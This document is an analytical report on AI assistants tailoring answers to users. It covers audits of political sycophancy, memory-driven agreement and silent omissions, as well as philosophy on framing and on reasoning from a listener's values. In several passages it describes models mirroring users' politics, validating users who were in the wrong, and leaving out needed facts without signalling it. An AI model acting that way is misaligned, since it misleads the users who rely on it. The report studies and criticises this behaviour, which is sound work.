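Even without a biography, a user's vocabulary affected which side a model supported. When matched questions differed only in loaded terms, such as "undocumented migrants" and "illegal immigrants", the seven open-weight models switched sides in 16.9% of pairs. The three closed models, including Claude Haiku 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna, switched in 4.2%.

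The two terms imply different things, so a model may reasonably respond to them differently. But in these cases the user's framing changed the model's position, which is the reverse of moral reframing. If a worried parent asks about "putting chemicals into" a child, that wording could affect the answer before the assistant considers the parent's values.

All of these results are about the positions models take. A multiple-choice answer has no wording that could contain a moral frame, and in the free-response part of the experiment, the judges scored only political stance.

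### Omissions outside politics

Models also select facts based on user traits unrelated to politics. *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) tested six models on advice about quitting smoking, with users of different ages and levels of expertise. Every model mentioned prescription medication less often to teenagers than to adults, by 32 to 67 percentage points. According to the paper, this is partly appropriate because some of the advice for adults does not suit minors.

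The results for expertise are harder to justify. Five of the six models gave experts fewer facts than they gave novices. Leaving out the basics may be reasonable if an expert already knows them, but an expert who doesn't gets a worse answer than a beginner would. This is not sycophancy, because the missing facts were not ones that experts would rather avoid.

Stored preferences can have a similar effect. *Remembered as Brief* (2026) examined assistants that save an instruction such as "keep it brief" or "don't lecture me" and apply it to later questions that the user did not have in mind. The models left out information that the user needed for a decision, and most of the time they gave no sign that anything was missing. A parent who once asked for shorter recipes could later get an answer about measles that omits the 3 in 100 figure.

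The user did ask for brevity, so this is better described as applying an instruction too widely. But it shows why an omission can be harder to notice than a change of position. A parent can disagree with advice to delay the vaccine, but can't tell that a figure is missing from an answer that otherwise seems complete.

### Real conversation histories

Jain and colleagues studied real people, whereas the users in these audits were mostly invented and the models usually received a tidy description of them. For two weeks, 38 American college students asked a chatbot running on GPT-4.1 Mini their everyday questions, an average of 90 each. The researchers then had GPT-4.1 Mini and Claude Sonnet 4 explain one possible government policy on each of ten topics, both with and without the student's conversation history. Students rated how close each explanation was to their own political views, without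 knowing whether the model had seen their history.

Adding the history made no detectable difference on average, but the result depended on whether the model could work out the student's politics. GPT-4.1 Mini guessed them at least somewhat accurately for 71% of the students, and Claude Sonnet 4 for 45%. When the guess was very accurate, the explanations with history were a quarter to half a point closer to the student's views, on a four-point scale, than when the model couldn't infer the student's politics.

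An ordinary chat history can therefore be enough for a model to mirror a user's politics, though the effect was modest and the study included few students. The prompt let the models choose which policy to explain, so the study doesn't establish why a conservative student might have given a higher rating. The model may have picked a conservative policy, described a neutral one in conservative terms, or done both.

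The same researchers found larger changes in personal advice. They took ten situations from a Reddit forum. Readers there had decided that the person asking was in the wrong in each one, and the researchers counted an answer as sycophantic if it did not even hint at this. With no information about the user, Gemini 2.5 Pro gave sycophantic answers 30% of the time. With a memory profile, a summary of the student's conversations, its rate was 45 percentage points higher. The increase was 33 points for Claude Sonnet 4 and 16 for GPT-4.1 Mini, while GPT-5.1 showed no significant change.

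Some models also became more agreeable after long conversations that contained nothing about the user, by 9 points for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 15 for Llama 4 Scout, so information about the user is not the whole explanation. An audit of memory therefore needs a comparison with irrelevant memories. *From Benchmarks to Behaviors* (2026) tests which sources an AI agent cites, and uses a note that the user keeps a houseplant as the irrelevant memory.

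### Warmer answers and wrong answers

In *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence*, Kelley and Riedl (2026) distinguish between two ways of adapting to a user. Affective alignment means adapting tone, for example by showing empathy and acknowledging feelings. Epistemic alignment means adopting the user's beliefs. In their view, personalization should ideally change only affective alignment.

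Researchers gave nine models invented user profiles containing details such as age, education and personality, but no political views. An AI judge then compared each personalized answer with a generic one. If personalization made no difference, the judge would pick the personalized answer half the time.

| Task | Quality compared | Personalized answer had more of it |
|---|---|---|
| Personal advice | Emotional validation | 66% |
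| Personal advice | Acceptance of how the user sees the problem | 27% |
| Judging the user's behavior | Emotional validation | 64% |
| Judging the user's behavior | Blame placed on the user | 50% |
| Debate | Openness to the user's position | 70% |

In personal advice, models became both warmer and more likely to challenge the user's view of the problem. This seems to conflict with the rise in agreement that Jain and colleagues found. One possible explanation is that Jain and colleagues told models to personalize when they supplied the memory profile, whereas Kelley and Riedl gave no instructions on how to use theirs.

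The debate result looks more like sycophancy, but the judge was told to treat hedging words such as "might" and "perhaps" as signs of openness, so a model could score higher by sounding less certain without giving up any of its argument. In longer debates, which the researchers ran with only one model, the model abandoned its position significantly more often when it faced arguments full of the user's personal experiences, but not when it was given a profile alone.

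The most relevant test for an assistant that answers factual questions used 999 multiple-choice questions on law and philosophy. When the user claimed to believe strongly in a wrong answer, the models' accuracy fell by about 14 or 15 percentage points on average, with or without a profile of the user. Having a profile did not systematically make models more likely to agree with the wrong answer, and it made one model agree less often.

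This suggests that, for a question about measles, a parent's confident mistake about the vaccine is more likely to make the answer wrong than a saved description of the parent's personality. A profile that mentioned politics or distrust of vaccines might have a different effect. The models also had to reply with a single letter, so they could not keep the right answer while changing the reasons or supporting facts.

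## When the moral frame changes, is it still the same claim?

The audits of AI assistants rarely caught a moral frame changing by itself. Reasons, facts and positions tended to change with it. To judge whether two answers still make the same claim, it helps to separate each of them into five elements:

- **The factual claim**, such as that two doses of measles vaccine are about 97% effective.
- **The moral words**, such as "duty" or "disgusting".
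- **The reasons**, which connect the claim to something the reader values.
- **The further factual assertions** that those reasons bring in.
- **The recommendation**, whether stated or implied.

Two versions clearly make the same claim if only their moral words differ. This is rare, because appealing to a different value usually requires a different reason, and the new reason usually depends on facts of its own.

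### Two arguments for universal healthcare

Jansson and Strimling's experiment included two arguments for universal healthcare. In the binding argument, universal healthcare is "a way of purifying America" of infectious diseases that uninsured people spread, and it keeps the country strong enough to face its enemies. In the individualizing argument, American healthcare is "inherently unfair and unjust", and everyone should have the doctors and medicine they need.

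| Element | Binding argument | Individualizing argument |
|---|---|---|
| Factual claim in common | none | none |
| Moral words | "purifying", "strong", "enemies" | "unfair", "unjust" |
| Reasons | The nation should be free of disease and able to defend itself | Access to care should not depend on wealth or luck |
| Further factual assertions | Uninsured people spread some of the most infectious diseases; covering them would reduce this and strengthen the country | Some people cannot get the care they need, while the rich can |
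| Recommendation | Support universal healthcare | Support universal healthcare |

Only the conclusion is the same. Evidence that uninsured people spread no more disease than anyone else would undermine the binding argument but not the individualizing one. Two people who read different versions could therefore agree about the policy but change their minds in response to different evidence.

They might also want different policies. Free vaccines and free treatment for contagious diseases could satisfy someone who wants to stop infection, but someone who objects to unfair access would want cancer care covered too.

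The arguments in another pair differ even in what they recommend, though both support the position that the government should expand its reach to solve more of the country's problems. The binding argument is for more means to maintain order, and the individualizing argument is for more intervention to secure equal opportunities and rights. A reader could easily want one of these and oppose the other.

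Some reasons depend on very few additional facts. In the binding argument against adultery, an affair betrays a spouse's loyalty, which is close to true by definition. The individualizing argument includes predictions about the spouse's self-confidence and fear of abandonment, which could be wrong.

Jansson and Strimling deliberately changed more than the words. They describe an earlier study whose one-sentence messages differed more in phrasing than in content. Liberals in that study responded to liberal positions framed in terms of binding values, which liberals generally give little weight. Jansson and Strimling conclude that moral wording alone does not produce the pattern expected from people's values. If so, much of the persuasive effect may come from the new reasons, and an assistant that changed only the words could lose most of that effect.

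### The measles answers

With the measles answers from the start of this report, the factual claim stays the same and nearly everything else varies.

| Element | Care | Loyalty | Authority | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moral words | "miserable", "protecting" | "good neighbors" | "duty" | "disgusting", "clean" |
| Reason | Spare a child from suffering | Protect people who can't have the vaccine | Follow the experts and do a parent's duty | Keep a child's body uncontaminated |
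| Further factual assertions | Measles can cause serious complications; vaccinated people have milder cases | Some people can't have the vaccine; vaccinated people who catch measles are less likely to spread it | Doctors and the CDC recommend two doses for every child, at certain ages | None |
| Recommendation | Implied | Implied | Stated | Implied |

Most of the added facts are true. Measles can lead to encephalitis, an inflammation of the brain that the consumer medicine guide *Worst Pills, Best Pills* describes as rare but serious. Vaccinated people tend to have milder cases. *CDC: All Eligible Persons Should Receive Two MMR Vaccine Shots* reports that in a large Dutch outbreak in 2013–14, none of the twice-vaccinated people who caught measles had complications or needed to go to the hospital, compared with about 14.5% of unvaccinated cases.

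The loyalty version exaggerates slightly when it says that people too young for the vaccine depend on everyone else. Babies under six months have some protection from their mothers' antibodies, as Emily Oster explains in her newsletter for parents. From six months, a baby can have an early dose if exposure is a concern. Babies are still at risk, especially when cases rise, so the reason would still hold if it were worded more carefully.

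The authority version contains a mistake. Its recommendation is for "every child", but some people's immune systems are too weak for the vaccine, as the loyalty version correctly mentions. The CDC's page for clinicians recommends two doses for "children", without the "every". The error is easy to miss unless the two answers are read side by side.

The purity version adds no checkable facts, but it changes the factual claim. The vaccine is 97% effective at "preventing measles" in the plain answer and at "keeping it out" in the purity version. The CDC explains that the vaccine works by getting the body to produce antibodies. It does not form a barrier around the child, and a parent who pictured one would misunderstand what the 97% measures.

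None of the four values is evidence that the figure is correct. But some of the moral reasons depend on the figure. If the vaccine worked only 10% of the time, it would spare few children from measles and protect few neighbors, so the care and loyalty reasons would be much weaker. The loyalty reason also depends on the fact that 3 in 100 can still catch the disease. In *If Your Vaccine Works, Why Do You Care If I Get One?*, a parent of vaccinated children points out that "protected" doesn't mean "invincible", so even a vaccinated child is safer among vaccinated neighbors.

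Authority works differently, because some appeals to it are evidence for the claim. Doctors have presumably looked at the studies, so their recommendation is some evidence that a vaccine is effective. A duty to keep to the schedule is not evidence of this, since it would sound just as binding if the figure were 60%.

Each version also leaves out some facts that its own value makes relevant. Worst Pills, Best Pills summarizes a review of clinical studies that found a small association between measles vaccines and febrile seizures, which are convulsions caused by a high fever. A parent who cares most about a child's suffering would want to know about this as well as about encephalitis. The care version appeals to that concern but covers only the harms of the disease.

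Readers will infer more than the sentences state. A parent might gather from the care version that the vaccine has no side effects, and from the loyalty version that hesitant parents are bad neighbors. Purity language about keeping a disease out could suggest that foreigners bring it in. But according to ABC News (2026), only 10 of the US cases reported in 2026 by early June were among international travelers, while about 92% were among people who were unvaccinated or whose vaccination status was unknown.

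Once "every child" and "keeping it out" are corrected, all four versions could appear in one answer without contradiction. An assistant's developers could automate this check by generating every version of an answer and looking for statements that can't all be true. But versions that pass can still omit different things. A parent would learn something different from each of the corrected measles answers, even though they all make the same factual claim.

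### Should a change of wording change a decision?

A parent who reacts differently to the care and loyalty versions may be responding to different information. Psychologists and philosophers have long argued about a harder case, in which the wording changes but the information is supposed to stay the same.

The best-known example is a 1981 experiment by the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, which Sher and McKenzie describe in *Framing Effects*. Participants imagined that a disease was expected to kill 600 people and chose between two programs. One would save 200 people for certain. The other had a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody, which also averages 200 saved. Most people preferred the certain option.

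Other participants read descriptions of the same programs in terms of deaths. Under one program, 400 people would die. Under the other, there was a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that all 600 would. This group tended to prefer the gamble.

Tversky and Kahneman argued in 1986 that such reversals break a basic rule of rational choice they called description invariance, which says that equivalent descriptions of a problem should lead to the same decision. If they are right, and if a loyalty version and a purity version were equivalent, a parent who vaccinated after reading one and refused after reading the other would be making a mistake.

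Sher and McKenzie reply that two logically equivalent descriptions can give a listener different information, because speakers don't choose their words at random. People are more likely to mention a research team's success rate if the team is generally impressive, and its failure rate if it isn't. A listener who hears the success rate can therefore reasonably think better of the team.

Honda and colleagues (2018) illustrate the idea with a 500 ml glass that contains 250 ml of water. The theory predicts that people will call the glass "half full" more often if it was empty before than if it was full. A listener who hears "half full" can then infer something about the glass's history as well as its contents. *On glasses half full or half empty* concludes that the dispute is about interpretation, since nobody can judge whether a choice is rational without first settling what the chooser reasonably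 took the words to mean.

This defense of listeners creates a problem for tailored answers. When a doctor describes measles as a danger to the neighbors, a patient can infer that spread is one of the more important things about the disease. But an assistant that tailors its answers chooses the frame based on what it knows about the user, so the emphasis on neighbors reflects the user's profile and reveals little about measles. A user who makes the usual, sensible inference will be misled, even if every sentence is true.

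In *Framing, equivalence, and rational inference*, Mandel (2022) questions whether the descriptions in these experiments are equivalent. Someone might read "200 people will be saved" as "at least 200", and then the two sets of options would not match. If the descriptions differ in meaning, he argues, the experiments can't show that people are irrational. This objection applies even more strongly to moral reframing, where the versions often differ in their facts.

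### Can it be rational to respond to a moral frame?

The philosopher José Luis Bermúdez goes further than Sher and McKenzie. He argues that a person can rationally value the same outcome differently under two descriptions, even when they know that both describe the same thing.

One of Bermúdez's examples is Agamemnon, the Greek king who must sacrifice his daughter Iphigenia before his fleet can sail to Troy. Agamemnon would rather follow the goddess Artemis's will than fail his ships and people, but he would rather fail them than murder his daughter. He knows that following Artemis's will and murdering his daughter are the same act. Bermúdez thinks these preferences can be rational because each description brings out a real reason, and a person who ignored either reason would be missing part of the problem.

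Sher and McKenzie, in *Incomplete Preferences and Rational Framing Effects*, agree that responding to frames can be rational but offer a different explanation. Description invariance assumes that people can always rank two options or find them exactly equal, but someone whose values conflict may have no settled ranking. Their example is Jean-Paul Sartre's story of a young man torn between supporting his mother and fighting the Nazis. If neither option is better by his own values, he makes no mistake by choosing one when thinking as a son and the other when thinking as a citizen.

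Others reject Bermúdez's account. Fisher (2022), in *Defining preferences over framed outcomes does not secure agents' rationality*, objects that Agamemnon knows both descriptions refer to the same act, so he can't treat them as separate things to prefer. Weisel and Zultan (2022) argue that Bermúdez confuses preferences about an outcome with preferences about aspects of it. On their view, Agamemnon likes one aspect of the sacrifice, hates another, and faces an ordinary trade-off between them.

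Weisel and Zultan's explanation seems the simplest for a parent deciding about a vaccine. The parent cares about the neighbors and worries about side effects, and the loyalty version draws attention to the neighbors. The parent can reasonably give the neighbors more weight after being reminded of them.

But none of these arguments does much to defend a tailored answer. Agamemnon sees his choice under both descriptions, which is why it torments him. Bermúdez's rational decision-maker holds several frames in mind and compares the reasons each brings out. A user who receives only the loyalty version has one frame and may not know there were others. The arguments also concern what to choose rather than what is true. A parent can reasonably give more or less weight to protecting the neighbors, but the vaccine's effectiveness does not depend on anyone's preferences.

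### Congenial information and climate evidence

A frame that suits a person's values might still help them judge a fact fairly. Kahan, Jenkins-Smith and colleagues tested this in a 2011 experiment in the United States and England, with 2,829 participants after they removed people who finished implausibly fast. They described it in *Geoengineering and the Science Communication Environment*, later published as *Geoengineering and Climate Change Polarization* (2015).

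All participants read the same article about climate science, compiled from two real papers. According to the article, carbon dioxide leaves the atmosphere more slowly than scientists had thought, so serious harm would follow even if emissions stopped at once. Participants then rated how convincing the study was, whether its authors were biased, and whether its computer models were reliable.

Before the article, each participant read one of three invented news stories:

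- **Pollution limits.** Scientists called for stricter limits on carbon dioxide emissions.
- **Geoengineering.** The same scientists called for investment in large-scale technologies to counteract climate change, such as machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air.
- **Control.** A town required property developers to cover the cost of new traffic lights.

Kahan's research group, the Cultural Cognition Project, points out that proposals for dealing with climate change have no logical bearing on whether the study is sound. But the researchers expected them to matter psychologically. They had measured participants' values with questions about equality and government interference. People who favor hierarchy and individual freedom tend to value industry, so evidence of climate change may feel like an attack on something they admire. Geoengineering uses human technology to address the problem,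 so proposing it should make the evidence less threatening to them.

The results fitted this prediction. Hierarchical individualists rated the study 0.17 standard deviations more valid after the geoengineering story than after the one about pollution limits. Egalitarian communitarians, who hold the opposite values, rated it 0.20 lower. The two groups moved towards each other by similar amounts, and the average rating barely changed.

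The geoengineering story reduced the division only compared with the story about pollution limits. The groups were about as divided after it as after the irrelevant story about traffic lights. Kahan and colleagues respond that there is no "control condition" in the real world, where people hear about climate science together with proposals for what to do. But an assistant can answer a factual question without proposing anything, so the comparison with the traffic-light story is the relevant one for assistants.

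### Does such framing remove a bias or exploit one?

Kahan and colleagues believe they removed a distortion. In their view, a threat to people's values had kept people from considering the evidence openly, and the geoengineering story reduced that threat. They say their goal is for people to engage with the evidence open-mindedly, whatever they conclude.

Levy (2017), in *Nudges in a Post-truth World*, defends the related practice of presenting people with evidence from a source who shares their politics. He suggests that trusting such a source is part of people's reasoning rather than a way around it. It protects them from exploitation, much as trusting people with a good record protects them from incompetence. Even if he is right about human sources, the argument applies poorly to an assistant that adopts each user's values in turn, because its apparent agreement with a user is no sign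 that it is trustworthy.

Keeling (2017), in *Autonomy, Nudging and Post-Truth Politics*, replies that a person can be deceived while reasoning correctly. Suppose either of two pieces of evidence alone would lead you to choose A, but both together would lead you to choose B. Somebody who wants you to choose A can get you to do so by telling you only one of them, even though you reason correctly from the evidence you have.

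Skuce (2015), in *Does providing information on geoengineering reduce climate polarization?*, raises an even simpler objection to the geoengineering story, which presented geoengineering as certain to work and as a way to spare consumers and businesses the cost of cutting emissions. A National Academy of Sciences report put the cost of capturing carbon dioxide from the air at $400 to $1,000 per ton, well above the usual cost of cutting emissions. Skuce concludes that the experiment showed how misinformation can affect opinions about climate change. In terms of the five elements, the story's further factual assertions were false or one-sided, so the experiment can't show what a truthful congenial frame would do.

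The experiment also didn't measure how accurately participants judged the climate study, and two groups can agree more and still be wrong. If the study was sound, the geoengineering story made hierarchical individualists' ratings more accurate and egalitarian communitarians' ratings less accurate. But both groups may have become fairer if they had been judging the study by its politics. The ratings alone can't distinguish these possibilities.

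A better experiment would give some participants a sound study and others a flawed one. If a frame that fits participants' values removes a bias, they should become better at telling the sound study from the flawed one, but if it exploits a bias, they should become more willing to believe both.

How often people encounter such framing may also matter. McKenna, in *Persuasion and Intellectual Autonomy*, uses Kahan's work as an example of "science marketing". He argues that occasional use need not damage people's ability to think for themselves, and may even help it, but he accepts that constant steering could stop them from developing that ability. His defense relies partly on science communicators using these methods on a few contested subjects, whereas an assistant could use them in every answer.

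Kahan's approach can be applied truthfully to measles. Suppose a parent is suspicious of the vaccine because they dislike being told what to do. According to the Public Health Communications Collaborative, the American Academy of Pediatrics recommends letting families choose, for the first dose, between a vaccine against measles, mumps and rubella and one that also covers chickenpox. Mentioning this choice might make the parent more willing to consider the evidence, although it doesn't change the 97% figure. If it also made them more willing to believe that the vaccine was 100% effective, it would have made them less wary without improving their judgment.

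## Is it honest to give different people different moral reasons?

An assistant could correct every factual error in its answers about measles and still seem insincere. It appeals to loyalty when it tells one parent that good neighbors look out for each other, and to purity when it tells another that a child's body should stay clean. If it cares about neither value, it appears to be pretending.

Human campaigners face the same objection. Philosophers have mostly discussed it in connection with religion and politics, and those who defend the practice usually say speakers may argue from values they don't hold, as long as the listener knows this.

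### Arguing from the listener's premises

The practice is far older than moral foundations theory. Aristotle, in *Topics*, recommended arguing with people from their own opinions in everyday discussion.

Today "ad hominem" usually means a personal attack. According to Hitchcock's *Why there is no argumentum ad hominem fallacy*, for centuries it meant an argument that starts from what the listener has already accepted. John Locke described it in 1689 as pressing a man "with consequences drawn from his own principles or concessions". The listener can then accept the conclusion, give up one of the principles, or show that the conclusion doesn't follow.

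Hitchcock considers such arguments legitimate even when the speaker rejects the premises, but he points out that they show only that this listener is committed to the conclusion. In the 1820s, the logician Richard Whately identified the mistake of claiming that such an argument has established its conclusion for everybody.

In *The New Rhetoric*, Perelman and Olbrechts-Tyteca hold that all argument is relative to an audience. In a passage quoted in *Perelman's Universal Audience* (2002), they call an argument "persuasive" if it is presented as valid only for a particular audience, and "convincing" if it is meant to win the agreement of every rational being.

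A measles answer can contain both kinds of reason. The evidence for the 97% figure should convince anybody, whereas the appeal to being a good neighbor is for people who care about their neighbors. An assistant would make Whately's mistake if it treated that appeal as a reason that must persuade everyone.

### Reasoning from conjecture

The political philosopher John Rawls wanted to know how people with deeply different religions and philosophies could share a democracy on fair terms. In *The Idea of Public Reason Revisited* (1997), he describes one helpful kind of argument, called reasoning from conjecture. The speaker starts from what they believe is the listener's basic doctrine and tries to show that it is compatible with democratic justice. For example, an atheist might suggest to a believer that religious toleration is one of the limits God sets on our liberty.

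Rawls says conjecture must be "sincere and not manipulative". Speakers must openly explain their intentions and say that they do not assert the premises they argue from.

Bernie Sanders came close to this in a 2015 speech at Liberty University, an evangelical Christian institution. He described himself as a secularized Jew, then quoted the New Testament to argue that Christians should regard income inequality as a great moral issue. His listeners knew he was arguing from their scripture and not from his own faith.

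Later philosophers added two conditions. Wong, whose view Clayton and Stevens discuss, says that speakers must be open to changing their own minds. March says that they must sincerely believe their interpretation of the listener's doctrine is plausible. Under March's condition, an assistant should not tell a parent who values purity that purity plainly favors vaccination if it suspects that the parent has good reason, by the parent's own standards, to worry about the vaccine's ingredients.

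Rawls intended conjecture for a narrower purpose than promoting vaccines or persuading people in general. But his demand for openness makes sense on other subjects too, because a listener can be wrong about a speaker's values whatever they are discussing.

### Three objections to conjecture

In *The Ethics of Reasoning from Conjecture* (2012), Schwartzman defends the practice against three objections: that it is insincere, that it is a form of cultural imperialism, and that outsiders lack the authority to interpret other people's beliefs.

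Micah J. Schwartzman believes that insincere officials disrespect the people they govern and corrupt public deliberation, according to his University of Virginia profile. Open conjecture can still be sincere because the speaker never claims to hold the premise.

Outsiders who reinterpret a community's tradition may seem to be engaging in cultural imperialism by bending it to their own politics. According to Badano and Nuti's *The limits of conjecture* (2019), Schwartzman's own concern is the heavy personal burden on religious citizens of accepting liberal rules for political debate. Conjecture could ease that burden by showing believers that they need not choose between their faith and those rules. They also remain free to reject the interpretation.

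Schwartzman suggests that outsiders whose authority is questioned can present their scholarly credentials. If some believers insist that nobody outside the faith can understand it, the outsider can reply that such a view is a poor basis for exercising political power over people who can't understand it.

An assistant may know a great deal about Catholic teaching or Islamic law, but it can't claim the same authority on a parent's sense of loyalty, which is not a doctrine with a scholarly literature. The parent is the best judge of what that loyalty requires, so the assistant should offer its argument as a suggestion the parent can correct.

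### An honest argument can still seem dishonest

Clayton and Stevens accept that an outsider can reason from conjecture sincerely, but they doubt that listeners will believe the outsider is sincere. Listeners may suspect bias or find it arrogant for an outsider to explain their own faith to them. Admitting disbelief can make things worse, because a speaker who says "I think your belief is false, but if I held it, I would support this policy" is being honest but may seem to have little respect for the belief.

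They would therefore leave most of this work to people who share the listener's faith. An assistant belongs to no church, army or country, so speaking as a member of one would be the pretense that Rawls ruled out. It can still tell a Catholic parent what Catholic bishops have said about a vaccine, and make clear whose words they are.

Openness may also make moral reframing less persuasive. In the 2023 study of a candidate who used the language of the binding foundations, participants read that his own principles matched that language. Isiminger and Giner-Sorolla suggest that conservatives may have supported him because he seemed genuine. If so, an assistant that admits it doesn't share the user's value might be less persuasive. In the phone-ad experiment, disclosing the tailoring made no detectable difference, but the ads did not depend on readers trusting a speaker's moral commitments.

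Badano and Nuti argue that few people have the skill to reason from conjecture well, and that most listeners don't hold a consistent, worked-out doctrine to reason from. Their example is the effort to stop Muslim citizens from being drawn into extremism. They trace extremism to social, economic and political causes rather than to doctrine. Similarly, if a parent distrusts vaccines because a doctor once dismissed her concerns, even a sincere argument about loyalty would not address the cause of her distrust.

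### How people feel about doing it

Isiminger and Giner-Sorolla's study shows how the sincerity objection affects people choosing between messages written for different values. Most of the liberals in the study chose a message written for conservative values over one written for liberal values. Participants then rated, on seven-point scales, how far various reasons explained their choice.

Each additional point participants gave to staying true to their own beliefs multiplied their odds of choosing the liberal message by 1.53. Each additional point for effectiveness multiplied those odds by 0.61, so people who cared more about effectiveness were more likely to reframe. How strongly participants identified with environmentalists made no clear difference.

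Even those who reframed felt slightly better about the liberal message, which they had turned down, than about the conservative one. On a five-point scale of feeling comfortable, content and sincere, they averaged 3.27 for the liberal message and 3.09 for the conservative one. But they felt little guilt. Their negative feelings, such as dishonesty, averaged 1.28, where 1 means "not at all".

Participants' comments show that people can send the same message with different attitudes. One participant who reframed wrote, "While I'm not conservative, it doesn't mean that I don't believe those things either." That person would not be pretending. Another chose the same message out of contempt, explaining that conservatives "broadly do not care" about poor communities. A third refused to use it because "it felt too disingenuous".

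The study is limited as evidence about motives. Participants gave their reasons after choosing, so some may have been justifying a choice they had made for other reasons. Their conservative audience was also imaginary. Feeling comfortable is a poor test of honesty too, since a speaker who has contempt for the audience may still feel comfortable.

Still, some people have scruples about reframing. Isiminger and Giner-Sorolla report that in Feinberg and Willer's 2015 work, a fifth of the liberals who recognized the reframed argument as more effective said they would not present it, compared with 6% of the conservatives. A developer can't count on similar scruples in an assistant, because a single instruction is usually enough to make a model reframe. The developer would need rules about wording and disclosure instead.

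### "If you value loyalty" and "we who love our country"

Small differences in wording determine what an assistant claims about itself. Here are three ways to present the same patriotic reason for vaccinating:

| Wording | What the assistant asserts |
|---|---|
| "If loyalty to your country matters to you, vaccination helped the United States eliminate measles in 2000." | A fact, and its relevance to a value the user may hold |
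| "Loyal citizens help keep their country free of measles." | The same relevance, plus a view about what loyalty requires |
| "As people who love our country, we should keep it free of measles." | All of this, plus that the assistant is a citizen who loves the country |

The third version is false whether or not an AI can have values, because an assistant is not a citizen of any country. It also invites the user to trust the assistant as a fellow patriot, so the false statement may be what persuades them.

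The second version is harder to judge. Someone who states a moral principle without qualification normally implies that they accept it. But they can accept that loyalty matters without ranking it first. A doctor who has five reasons for recommending a vaccine isn't lying when she mentions only the one most likely to interest her patient, unless she falsely says it is her own main reason.

The first version comes closest to Rawls's conjecture, although the word "if" does not meet all of his conditions. The user still can't tell whether the assistant shares the value or why it brought up loyalty. If the assistant got the idea from a saved note, it could say so: "You told me in March that your country means a lot to you, so you may find this reason relevant." Whether hiding the tailoring is manipulative is a separate question.

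Conditional phrasing can also pressure the user. "If you really love your country, you'll vaccinate" implies that a parent who hesitates is disloyal. An honest conditional should leave the parent free to answer that loyalty matters but does not settle this decision.

### Does an assistant have values to misrepresent?

People disagree about whether an assistant can be insincere. One view is that it can't, because it has no values to misrepresent. A language model can write about loyalty as easily as about chess openings, and on this view it cares about neither. Similarly, if a leaflet misleads people, they blame whoever wrote or paid for it rather than calling the leaflet insincere.

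Pretending to share a user's values can do harm even if assistants have no values. In that case, "I care about this country as much as you do" is false whenever an assistant says it, but the user may believe it and trust the assistant more as a result. The companies that build and deploy the assistant, rather than the assistant itself, are then responsible for that.

The opposite view is that training gives a model lasting dispositions that work like values, whether or not it has feelings. A model might consistently give weight to harm, refuse some requests for that reason, and defend the refusal when a user objects. If that model argued from purity as though it were its main concern, it would misrepresent itself much as a person would.

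The audits give some reason to doubt that these dispositions are stable. In the audit of 13 models, every model's political position shifted in response to the user's political group. But people also adjust what they say to suit their listeners, and we don't usually conclude that they have no values. A model could have firm dispositions about honesty and harm but much weaker ones about air quality rules.

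An assistant can speak honestly without settling this dispute. "If loyalty matters to you" is acceptable on both views because it isn't a claim about the assistant's own values. But if a user asks, "Do you think loyalty matters?", the assistant has to describe itself, and it should give every user the same description, including any uncertainty about whether it has values.

*Motive Matters* distinguishes between people whose disagreement is motivated by good reasons and people who merely offer good reasons for it. In its example, reasonable people can disagree about affirmative action, but a racist who joins the debate does not become one of them by giving respectable arguments.

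An assistant could likewise give a user a good reason that serves someone else's purpose. For example, a public clinic and a vaccine manufacturer might both deploy an assistant that appeals to loyalty in the same words. If Rawls's requirement to explain one's intentions applies here, the user should be able to find out who wants them persuaded.

### One speaker, many audiences

A speaker can be open with one listener without being honest with all of them. A speaker passes the publicity test if they could let each listener see what they told everyone else. Immanuel Kant proposed a similar test for politics in 1795, under which a plan that affects other people's rights is unjust if it would fail once it became public.

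Suppose an assistant tells one parent "we conservatives believe in protecting our communities" and another "we progressives believe in protecting our communities". If the parents compared answers, they would see that it had lied about itself to at least one of them. If the answers had instead begun "if loyalty matters to you" and "if preventing suffering matters to you", the parents would find different reasons but no false claim about the assistant.

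The test has limits. An assistant could publish all its answers and still have the facts wrong. A completely honest message may also annoy people outside its intended audience.

Hersh and Schaffner (2013) studied that kind of annoyance among voters in *Targeted Campaign Appeals and the Value of Ambiguity*. In several survey experiments, voters rarely preferred an appeal aimed at their own group to a general one. "Mistargeted" voters, who saw an appeal aimed at a group they did not belong to, penalized the candidate enough to cancel out any gains from targeting.

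*When Pandering is Not Persuasive* (Hersh and Schaffner, 2011), an earlier conference paper, describes one such experiment. In October 2010, 2,500 Americans read about an invented candidate for Congress named Williams. The researchers randomly made him a Democrat or a Republican and had him vow to "work hard on behalf of" one of four groups: the middle class, Latinos, unions or religious conservatives. Participants then rated how likely they were to vote for him on a scale from 0 to 100.

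Williams scored near 50 when he promised to work for the middle class, and mostly around 30 when he named a narrower group. When he appealed to religious conservatives, he scored 40.5 as a Republican but 23.4 as a Democrat. Among born-again Christians, this appeal did significantly better than the middle-class one for the Republican, but worse for the Democrat. Targeting therefore helped only when the appeal fit the candidate's party, consistent with the idea that listeners care whether a speaker seems genuine.

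The experiment was better at detecting the penalty than the benefit, and could easily have missed a modest gain among union members. About 7% of participants belonged to a union, or roughly 22 people for each of the eight versions. The researchers also left out the roughly one third of all participants who answered "not sure".

Promising to work for a group is also different from giving it a moral reason. A voter outside the union may reasonably expect Williams to put unions ahead of everyone else. A parent who sees that another family's answer about measles mentioned loyalty loses nothing, because the vaccine works equally well for both families, so the penalty for moral reframing could be much smaller.

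The results do show why a speaker might keep messages private: if outsiders punish targeted appeals, candidates gain by hiding them. The 2011 paper cites research on the 2004 presidential campaign in which candidates raised divisive social issues more often in targeted media than in television advertisements. A private conversation with an assistant is even harder for outsiders to see than a leaflet in the mail. Users can share screenshots, but few will have a reason to compare the answers they got to an ordinary question about measles.

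### Do people need to share their reasons?

Even if every tailored answer is honest, bad reasons may be harder to challenge when people no longer hear the same argument. A newspaper editorial gives all its readers the same reasons, so a critic can answer those reasons in public. If an assistant privately gives millions of people different reasons for the same conclusion, a critic who refutes one reason will reach only some of the people the assistant persuaded. Two parents could agree that their children should have the vaccine but be unable to help each other spot a bad reason, because neither has seen the other's.

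Rawls gives this worry a theoretical basis. He defines public justification as reasoning from premises that the speaker accepts and thinks others could reasonably accept, and from evidence that everyone can inspect. In conjecture, the speaker argues from premises they think the listener holds but don't accept themselves, so it does not meet this definition. Rawls says explicitly that conjecture is not a form of public reasoning.

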